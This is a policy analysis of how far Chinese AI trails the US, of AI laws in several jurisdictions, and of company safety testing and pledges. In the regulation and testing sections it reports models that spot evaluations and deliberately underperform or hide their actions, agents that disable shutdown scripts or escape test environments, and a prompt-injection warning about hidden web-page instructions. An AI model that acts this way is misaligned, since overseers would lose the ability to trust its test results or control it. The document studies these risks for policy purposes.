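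Distillation is one of several ways Chinese labs benefit from following American ones. ChinaTalk's analysis compares the Chinese labs to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. They can adopt methods that American labs have already shown to work and buy training tasks a few months later for a fraction of the original price. Some may also steal secrets. The analysis concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. Kyle Chan gave the labs more credit, testifying to a committee of the US House of Representatives that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain their progress.

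A developer that catches up by copying the leaders would gain much less from copying once it drew level, so overtaking is harder than catching up. American defences may also make copying more difficult. ChinaTalk reports that, according to Anthropic, new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them, and resellers already offer access to its Claude models through foreign addresses. Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but customers can still see a coding agent's actions and use them as training examples.

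A better training method could suddenly change which developers are ahead, because it gives the same capability with fewer chips. DeepSeek is known for such savings. But ChinaTalk's analysis cites Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who sees little reason to expect labs with few chips to find improvements faster, since labs with many chips can run more experiments. Chinese discoveries also reach American labs quickly when the developers publish them. Yao thought China was very good at repeating what others had shown was possible, but still lacked enough people willing to take risks on unproven research.

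Benchmarks can also hide weaknesses. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that the strong scores of Z.ai's later model are genuine but that the model is probably narrower than its American rivals. Many companies buy training data for the benchmarks where they trail, so a model may match a competitor on those benchmarks and still do worse on unfamiliar tasks. A system trying to evade human control would face many such tasks.

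### Automated AI research in China

The lag could also grow or shrink quickly if AI systems take over the work of building better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Each generation would help design the next, so a small lead might become a large one.

Western observers may have underestimated Chinese work on automating AI research. Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that they were looking for American terms. Many Chinese scientists expect human-level AI to need physical experience, gained through robots, and don't describe automated coding as the main way to reach it. Their labs have still automated parts of research because it is useful. Two organizations have described such automation without calling it recursive self-improvement. In September 2025, the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that feeds records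 of agents' work back into training, and claimed that it had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026, the company MiniMax claimed that AI was generating 80 percent of its newly committed code.

Both figures come from the developers. A count of new designs does not measure how many were worth using, and people may still decide what to build when AI writes most of the code. Qian's examples do show that official plans and chief executives' speeches are poor guides to what a lab is doing.

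By late 2026, the silence Qian had described was ending. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* covers a September paper by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions. In the plan's first stage, an AI carries out improvement procedures designed by people, and in the last it keeps refining the improvement methods themselves. The paper gives no timetable and recommends strict safeguards, including verified test environments. Also in September, Z.ai said it would put about 60 percent of its new funds into its next models and a "fully self-training system". Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, reports that Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie called self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI in November, while warning of new risks for human oversight. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*,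 quotes Tencent's chief AI scientist calling self-improvement "a very plain idea".

This kind of ambition makes it more likely that China will eventually build a system able to escape control, but it does not give China the lead. Automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told CNA that Chinese researchers get a lot out of scarce hardware, but that the constraints "do still bite". If research comes to depend mainly on how many AI workers a company can run, the American advantage in computing power may matter more than it does now.

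To be first, a Chinese developer would have to make up a lag of about seven months, or nine counting unreleased models, and would lose the benefit of following as it caught up. A cheap new training method, the theft of an American model or a long American pause could make that possible. If only the first system mattered and Chinese systems were twice as risky as Western ones, China would account for most of the risk only with a chance of being first above one in three. The evidence on chips suggests that its chance is lower.

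A lag of months gives little reassurance if the later systems can also cause a catastrophe. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a CNAS report on the security risks of Chinese AI, recommends judging Chinese systems by what they can do rather than by how far they trail. The lag can also affect how companies perceive the danger. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke) recounts that Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to "also feel the risks".

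### Developers in other countries

The other non-Western countries are much less likely to lead, and most rely on American chips. Europe is hardly a contender either. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 argues that Europe has the money and talent but no serious interest in competing.

The Gulf states have money and energy, but they are more likely to host a dangerous system than to develop one. In the United Arab Emirates, the state-backed Technology Innovation Institute published Falcon 180B in 2023, then one of the largest open-weight models. In 2025, G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model based on Alibaba's Qwen. G42 is also building a vast data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, but it needs US export licences for the chips, and OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate the first part. If OpenAI trained a dangerous system there, the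 developer would still be Western. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, also depends on American chips.

South Korea has more of the necessary industry. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, which gives the country some bargaining power over chip supply. In 2025, the government chose five teams, including Naver and LG, to compete in building a national model, and Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 processors to the government and several companies. LG's EXAONE models have performed well for their size. But South Korea would have to concentrate far more computing power in one developer to lead, and the US government could restrict the supply of processors.

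Japan makes much of the equipment and material that chip factories use, and its state-backed company Rapidus hopes to mass-produce advanced chips from 2027. Its AI developers work on a smaller scale. Sakana AI in Tokyo is best known for The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that automates machine-learning research by directing language models, including models from American companies. Japan could contribute an important method through such research, but a lab with more computing power would probably use it at full scale first.

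India has many engineers and a government programme that gives developers subsidised access to imported processors. Sarvam AI, which the government selected in 2025 to build a national model, released Sarvam-M that year by further training a model from the French company Mistral. It is implausible that an Indian developer would be the first to build a dangerous system without much larger investment.

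Russia's main developers are the bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex. Sberbank published a version of GigaChat 3 Ultra, with about 700 billion parameters, in late 2025. Western sanctions have barred sales of advanced processors to Russia since 2022, so it must smuggle them or get them from China. This makes Russia very unlikely to take the lead.

Countries that can't lead in AI development may still matter later, since they can build on open weights or foreign help. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, the analyst Lily Ottinger says she learned on a visit to China that a Chinese company was helping Kazakhstan with its national AI programme. If a dangerous system could be copied cheaply, the number of developers would matter more than which one was first.

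### Secret state and military projects

All of these comparisons rest on what companies and governments disclose. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* observes that neither the US and Chinese governments nor the companies in either country have an incentive to reveal their progress or constraints. The true state of the competition is therefore rarely visible until some development exposes it.

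The Chinese state has the power to draw on private AI. Remler describes a 2017 law that obliges every organisation and citizen to assist national intelligence work, and a policy of "military-civil fusion" meant to make commercial advances available to the armed forces. Practical obstacles slow this process, but in Remler's view no Chinese company could refuse a request from the Communist Party. This is evidence that the army has access to commercial models, but not that it is secretly training a better one. Qian describes China's pursuit of AGI as a bottom-up movement rather than a Manhattan Project.

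Nationalisation of Chinese AI remains conjecture, one of three possible futures in the ChinaTalk discussion, but it could greatly change the lag. The AI Futures Project notes that both countries currently divide their chips among many companies and other uses. By the rough rule from IFP's figures, a project that pooled the chips of four equally equipped companies would gain two doublings of computing power, worth about six and a half months. Combining the companies' staff and software would take up some of that time.

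A secret project on that scale would be hard to hide completely. It would need thousands of scarce chips, a lot of electricity and researchers whose colleagues would notice their absence. Outsiders can estimate the capacity of a large data centre, as Epoch AI did for Horinger, but they can't tell from that what the chips are computing. A project inside an ordinary commercial data centre would be much harder to detect.

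The same is true in the United States, where the Manhattan Project stayed secret from the public for years. In 2024, a congressional commission on China urged Congress to fund a similar programme to build AGI. In 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. None of this proves that a secret American frontier project exists. If one did, it could use far more chips than a Chinese project, and perhaps models that American companies have not released.

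## Whether AI law is weaker outside the West

China regulates AI more heavily than the United Kingdom does, and its officials can keep a chatbot off the market, which no American agency has a general power to do. But China's binding rules barely address loss of control. The European Union and California have binding rules that do, although neither requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. The claim that non-Western programmes are "less regulated" is therefore false in general but partly true for misalignment.

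### What binds Chinese developers

China has no general AI law. Its regulators write a narrow rule for each new technology or use and build it on existing laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this method "small-incision". According to the same overview, the authorities had turned from writing rules to active supervision by 2026. Mint describes a basic difference from the United States: many of China's safeguards come from the government and don't depend on company pledges.

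China's most important rule for chatbots is the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. A company that offers the Chinese public an AI service able to sway opinion or mobilise people must register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and carry out a security assessment. In practice, companies complete both before launch, so officials can delay or refuse a service.

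Under TC260's 2024 security requirements, the developer writes at least 2,000 test questions for the assessment, covering 31 risks. Eight of these are breaches of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, and the rest include discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer. In the same document, TC260 told developers to be wary of AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it set no test for those abilities.

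The Interim Measures do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China, so a lab could run an experimental agent on its own servers for months without registering it.

Since September 2025, Chinese services have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Rules on human-like services, such as companion chatbots, followed on July 15, 2026. The South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) that two of the largest developers would withdraw products in response. Both sets of rules protect people who see or use AI output, but they give a developer no reason to check whether its agent would resist shutdown.

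Chinese reporting duties come closer to covering misalignment. A provider that finds its service producing illegal content must stop the output, correct the model and tell the authorities. Under separate rules in force since November 2025, companies that run networks must report major cybersecurity incidents, generally within four hours. That duty could apply if an AI agent broke into another company's systems, but probably not if an agent disabled its own shutdown script in a test and disrupted nothing else.

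### What only guides them

Official guidance goes much further than the binding rules. In May 2026, the CAC and two other government bodies issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. Despite the word "must", the guidelines set out what officials expect and carry no penalties of their own.

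TC260's frameworks are also guidance, and their language about loss of control has grown more urgent with each edition. The first, in 2024, said nobody could rule out a future AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself and seeking power. Framework 2.0, in 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. The preface to Framework 3.0, of September 2026, says AI has already shown a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势) as models learn on their own and recursively improve themselves. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed human foresight and control. One of the framework's principles is to "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

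These passages, translated from the Chinese, appear alongside others that support the opposite view. TC260 calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority". On catastrophic risks, it proposes only researching norms that everyone could accept, which suggests it does not yet have any to impose.

The new edition gives more practical guidance on agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, compares the edition's appendix on agents to personnel management. Under the appendix, each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person approves its riskier actions. Operators revoke a retired agent's credentials and stop any of its processes that are still running, which would make it harder for the agent to continue unnoticed.

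Framework 3.0 has official backing. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says that the CAC guided the work and that one of the CAC's technical centres helped write it. But a foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), described its contents as recommendations.

Chinese guidance can turn into binding rules quickly. Sheehan and Singer compare the frameworks to another voluntary document, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, but expect China to turn its guidance into standards much faster. TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary standards four months after the first framework came out. Ten days after Framework 2.0 came out, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

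In March 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI. Its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, used the first meeting to call for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". China has since begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, says in Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* would be the first of its kind in the world. Companies must follow a mandatory standard, whereas most Chinese standards are only recommended. How much this one reduces misalignment risk depends largely on whether the final text includes tests for loss of control or only protection against hackers.

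A general AI law is further off. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences want one that would require developers to monitor and assess the risk of catastrophe from loss of control. A Chinese diplomat told a UN meeting in August 2026 that the government was speeding up its research into legislation, but according to AI Safety in China, it is not certain that a law will pass.

### Content control and control of catastrophic risk

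The main gap in China's regime is that its content assessment checks a model's answers to questions but doesn't test what the model might do. To test for loss of control, evaluators have to give the model tools and a task, then watch whether it disables monitoring, copies itself or conceals its abilities. A model could refuse all the forbidden questions and still do any of these things. It might also behave well because it recognised the test. TC260 itself cites industry reports of models that noticed an evaluation and then deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done.

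The best recent evidence on what Chinese officials enforce comes from *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an Asia Society report in which visitors to the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai each describe what they saw and heard. Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that in practice "safety" means security and control of information. Developers told him that they follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. He concludes that regulators are not focused on AI escaping human control, and that American proposals framed around that risk are unlikely to get far in Beijing.

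Paul Triolo was more hopeful after the same conference. He thinks Chinese institutions no longer question whether frontier AI needs dedicated safety bodies and are now dividing up the work among them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for instance, has built tools for testing models and agents throughout development. But Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model. The laboratory also builds models, so it would be examining its competitors' models.

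The two accounts are compatible if state-backed researchers have taken up loss of control sooner than the officials who approve products. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, runs a testing programme that fits that explanation. In February 2026, it added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark. But according to AI Safety in China, the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the updated benchmark, and the results published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models.

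Senior Chinese officials have given mixed attention to loss of control. In September 2026, the CAC's Wang Lihong warned of frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. The same month, State Security Minister Chen Yixin listed six AI risks, which HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises. He put threats to political security first, followed by cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign technological monopolies, strain on governance and changes in warfare, and did not include loss of control. The omission may reflect a security minister's natural focus on subversion and spying, but it still matters because his ministry is more powerful than any Chinese AI safety institute.

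Regulators can act fast when an AI problem resembles a familiar security problem. OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI agent operate a user's computer and accounts, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. The industry ministry issued a warning in February, and the national cybersecurity emergency team warned in March that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data. TC260 then drafted a guide covering the program from installation to removal. The warnings and the guide mostly concerned outsiders hijacking an agent, though the emergency team also warned that an agent might misread what its user wanted.

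China's rules on AI content could still become useful against misalignment. Under them, the CAC keeps a register of public AI services, has a process for examining them and can refuse approval. Adding loss-of-control tests to the existing assessment would be a much smaller step than creating such a system from nothing. But Sheehan and Singer expect content to remain the main focus, and judge that Beijing still gives more weight to development than to risk.

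### Western law as it stands

The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest binding duties in the West. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The voluntary Code of Practice lists loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. Developers that don't sign the code must show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

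On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market, so a Chinese developer selling there has the same duties as an American one. Publishing the weights does not exempt a model with systemic risk.

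California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. Each company can choose which tests to use.

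SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks from this use. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The definition of such an incident has a large gap, because loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that quietly broke into another company's systems might fall under neither clause.

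New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It resembles California's law but sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting incidents. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, but it does not address loss of control.

No US federal statute imposes comparable duties. NIST's risk framework recommends keeping the ability to shut a system down, but companies are free to ignore it, as National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* notes. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal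 controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so no court can enforce it.

The United Kingdom has one of the world's most experienced government AI evaluators but no frontier AI law. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill, and that month Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one. British developers can still come under the EU's AI Act when they sell there.

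### South Korea, Japan and the United Arab Emirates

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. According to OhmyNews, it focuses on ten areas of use where mistakes can do serious harm, such as health care, nuclear power and hiring. In a provision closer to the Western laws, it also requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, prepare to handle safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry.

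Under Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, but the Act sets no penalties. The United Arab Emirates has no general AI law, and its 2024 charter of principles does not bind G42 or anyone else.

### How the jurisdictions compare

The table covers AI-specific duties and, for China, the general rules on cybersecurity incidents.

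| Jurisdiction | Must a developer test for loss of control? | Must it report incidents? | Can an authority block a release? | Do the duties cover models used only inside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | No; required tests mostly concern content | Illegal content and major cybersecurity incidents | Yes, for public services | No, apart from cybersecurity rules |
| European Union | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Yes, if serious | Not in advance, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Partly |
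| California | It must assess the risk, by its own method | Yes, within 15 days or 24 hours | No | Yes |
| New York (from January 2027) | Broadly as in California | Yes, within 72 hours | No | Broadly as in California |
| United States (federal) | No | No | No general power | No |
| United Kingdom | No | No | No general power | No |
| South Korea | It must assess risks in general, above a computing threshold | It must be ready to handle them | The ministry can order a company to stop a violation | Unclear |
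| Japan | No | No | No | No |
| United Arab Emirates | No | No | No general power | No |

China has the strongest control over public releases, but its officials use it mainly to examine content. Unlike Chinese law, European and Californian law gives companies a reason to put an agent through months of loss-of-control tests, so Chinese law is weaker in that respect. But AI law is not always weaker outside the West, since South Korea requires more on paper than Britain or the US federal government.

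The last column may matter most, since product rules apply too late for a system that escapes during testing. California's law applies at that stage. The EU's applies in part, since a company must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the computing threshold, and the code calls for risk assessment during development. But the AI Act exempts research on models not yet on the market, so it might not cover a model that a company never meant to sell.

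These differences probably affect the chance of stopping a misaligned system more than the chance of building one. Western laws mostly require what companies were already doing, as CSIS found for US state laws, which limits how much safer they make training. Requiring companies to report incidents adds more, because it can alert officials who would otherwise not find out.

### Where law on paper and enforcement part

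Western penalties vary widely in severity. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic spends that much on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes, at the rate Epoch AI estimates for the third quarter of 2026. The EU's fine of 3 percent of turnover would be a serious penalty, but the power to impose it is new. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government has promised companies at least a year's grace before it collects any fines.

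Politics can also weaken the written duties. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The EU has postponed part of its AI Act. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the rules for high-risk uses will now begin in December 2027 and August 2028. The delay has little effect on the duties for frontier models because the postponed rules concern uses such as hiring and credit.

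Western law is also hard to apply to Chinese developers. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was far below California's threshold for large developers. The European Commission could order a Chinese company to withdraw a model from Europe, but if the company had already published the weights, people who had downloaded them would still have their copies.

China's written rules are a poor guide to what regulators will require. Kristy Loke, another contributor to the Asia Society report, says the State Council, China's cabinet, accompanied the 2023 rules with a message telling regulators to apply them lightly and avoid deterring innovation. Loke expects a similar approach to open-weight models, with regulators banning clear misuse but letting companies that show care experiment. Officials may therefore enforce less than the text allows, but they can also demand more than it requires, because a company that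 needs the CAC's approval for its next product has good reason to agree to an informal request. The CAC could already be asking for loss-of-control tests in this way, but no published rule requires it to ask or requires companies to disclose the results.

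## What companies test, publish and commit to

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish far more about their safety testing than any leading Chinese developer does. Other Western companies are not clearly better than the Chinese ones, and xAI and Mistral score below Z.ai and Alibaba in the most detailed comparison of company practices. Non-Western companies therefore take less care than the three leading Western labs, but not less than Western companies in general. Most of this evidence, however, concerns what companies disclose, which can differ a lot from what they do.

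### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, compares AI companies in its AI Safety Index. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. They relied mainly on public documents, plus a survey that five of the companies answered.

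Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, each in the domains they knew best. One of them, Yi Zeng, is the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The Future of Life Institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the domain scores to get each company's overall score, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). In early December 2026, this was the newest edition listed on the Future of Life Institute's website.

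| Company | Home | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D- | C- | F |
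| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The six Western companies score 1.54 on average and the three Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of 0.80. The gap between the best and worst Western companies is nearly three times as large, at 2.33. The top three Western labs account for almost all of the difference between the regions, since the other three (Meta, xAI and Mistral) average 0.77.

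Existential safety is the domain closest to misalignment. It covers a company's strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its monitoring of models used inside the company, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers. Six of the nine companies fail, including three Western ones. The other three, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also do poorly. Reviewers found that even they had "no explicit safety strategy", and gave them higher grades mainly for their research and their help to outside researchers.

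The results differ for current harms, a domain graded partly on public safety benchmarks and companies' records on serious incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba both get a C-, ahead of Meta, xAI and Mistral. These grades are weak evidence about misalignment, because much of the domain concerns misuse, privacy and military work. But they suggest that missing documents and weak governance lower the Chinese companies' scores more than bad test results do.

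The reviewers' comments also make it hard to rank one region above the other among companies below the top three. They gave Z.ai and Alibaba slightly higher marks for having dedicated safety teams, and the institute credits Z.ai with some protection against threats from models used internally. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. It makes nearly identical recommendations to the three Chinese companies: publish a framework, create a channel for whistleblowers and stop leaving safety to the government.

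Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. This probably makes the grades harsh for everyone, but there is no obvious reason it would favour American companies over Chinese ones. A bigger limitation is that the grades cover only three Chinese companies, a small sample of Chinese AI. The institute chose companies mostly by their Arena ranking in April 2026, so it left out Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 appeared in July, as well as ByteDance and Tencent.

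### What companies report testing

Before releasing a frontier model, a careful developer checks whether it could help someone make weapons, break into computers, do AI research with little human help or deceive the people overseeing it. The reviewers received a table of what each company had published about such tests on its flagship model. All five American companies reported some testing related to misalignment, though in very different depth:

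- Anthropic reviewed records of Opus 4.7's training, tested whether it could carry out hidden tasks while under monitoring, and worked through the routes by which a misaligned model might do serious damage.
- OpenAI checked GPT-5.5 for deception in conversations like those in ChatGPT. It also had Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, test it for sabotage and for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.
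- Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3.1 Pro four tasks on acting by stealth and 11 on situational awareness, a model's grasp of what it is and what circumstances it is in.
- Meta tested whether Muse Spark would sabotage AI research or copy itself out of the company's control.
- xAI reported only a test of Grok 4.1's honesty and another of whether it tells users what they want to hear.

Every misalignment entry in the table is "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM-5, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3. Z.ai published GLM-5's score on finding flaws in real software, but it did so to advertise the model's skill.

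Even at leading labs, outside testing can finish too late to prevent loss of control. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time, by which point a dangerous system could already have escaped. The reviewers also found that almost no company gets a fully independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI, for instance, offer to pay their outside testers.

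In October 2026, the American research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of safety test results that covers many more Chinese models. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the firm examined 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It counted only specific results tied to a named model, such as tests of harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards), privacy or dangerous capabilities, and excluded general statements that a company had tested a model for safety.

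SemiAnalysis found such results for 31 releases, or 3.6 percent. Companies had published results by launch day for nine of those, about 1 percent of the total. The firm found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases, though the companies may have tested some of them privately.

These percentages make Chinese practice look worse than it probably is. The 857 models, issued in under six years, are likely to include many small variants and specialised tools, for which few people would expect a full safety report. But the count mixes several kinds of test, so a company could satisfy it by publishing a toxicity score, which would not show whether the model resists shutdown.

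SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so its count doesn't show how much less often Chinese companies publish. A fair Western count would have to include small open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi, as well as the flagships with long safety reports. The Western percentage would probably be higher than the Chinese one but could still be well below half.

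The same research found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public results covering hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reported on those dangers for their flagship models. This finding is better evidence for the premise than the 3.6 percent figure because it compares similar models and covers the relevant dangers.

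### The Seoul commitments

A frontier safety framework is meant to turn test results into decisions. Under OpenAI's framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI sets a "High" and a "Critical" capability level for each danger it tracks, and a model that reaches either level needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in hacking and in biology and chemistry, but below High in improving AI itself.

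At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds they had set.

Both sides have a mixed record on the first promise. The Future of Life Institute found that the five American companies in its index had signed it and published a framework. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, and Mistral had signed but had not published a framework by June 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed and have no framework.

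Two non-Western signatories published the safety frameworks they had promised. Naver released its AI Safety Framework in June 2024, and G42 released its Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025. Only Naver's covers loss of control. It calls for the company to evaluate its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has grown sixfold. Neither company is near the frontier, so neither has yet had to apply its framework to a hard case.

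Whether a company has signed such commitments is a poor guide to its overall record. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice but came last in the index. Meta refused to sign the EU code but came fourth, and a new version of its framework in April 2026 added loss of control to the dangers it covers, making it more relevant to misalignment.

### Chinese commitments and safety institutions

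In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with a research institute of the industry ministry. The signatories include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent.

The commitments ask companies to set realistic baselines for safety risks, prioritize safety and reliability tests, regularly attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". They are so broad that an outsider could hardly tell whether a company had broken them. One reviewer for the index dismissed such pledges as "generic". The commitments might still have some effect through the ministry, since a company that depends on official goodwill has a reason to take them seriously.

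China also has a body that it presents as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, while its Chinese name describes it as a research network and lists development before safety. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that it launched in February 2025 as a coalition of existing institutions. This spared the government from choosing among them.

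Its influential leaders include the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Singer and colleagues found its leaders' claim of government support credible, though the exact relationship was unclear. As of June 2025, its main job was to represent China abroad, and it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models. Its existence is evidence that well-connected people in China take catastrophic risk seriously, but it is little evidence of whether a company in Hangzhou or Beijing tests its next model for deception.

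The closest Chinese equivalent to a Western company's framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It covers loss of control as well as misuse, and divides models into three zones. Models in the green zone need only routine monitoring. Those that cross a "yellow line" need stronger safeguards and a more restricted release, and developers should suspend development or deployment of those that cross a "red line". In an accompanying study, the laboratory tested recent models for dangers including strategic deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research.

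This framework is at least as relevant to misalignment as several Western ones. A Chinese company could adopt something similar without inventing the method or copying it from a foreign competitor. But the framework binds no company, and none of the three Chinese developers in the index had published its own framework by June 2026. On this evidence, China falls short more in what commercial developers do with safety research than in the research itself.

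### How Western pledges have weakened

Western companies have kept their promise to publish safety frameworks better than their promise to stop development. Anthropic had long pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

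The reviewers say other labs have made similar changes. OpenAI's updated framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has weakened its own. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had damaged safety frameworks across the industry, since each company can now point to another as a reason not to stop.

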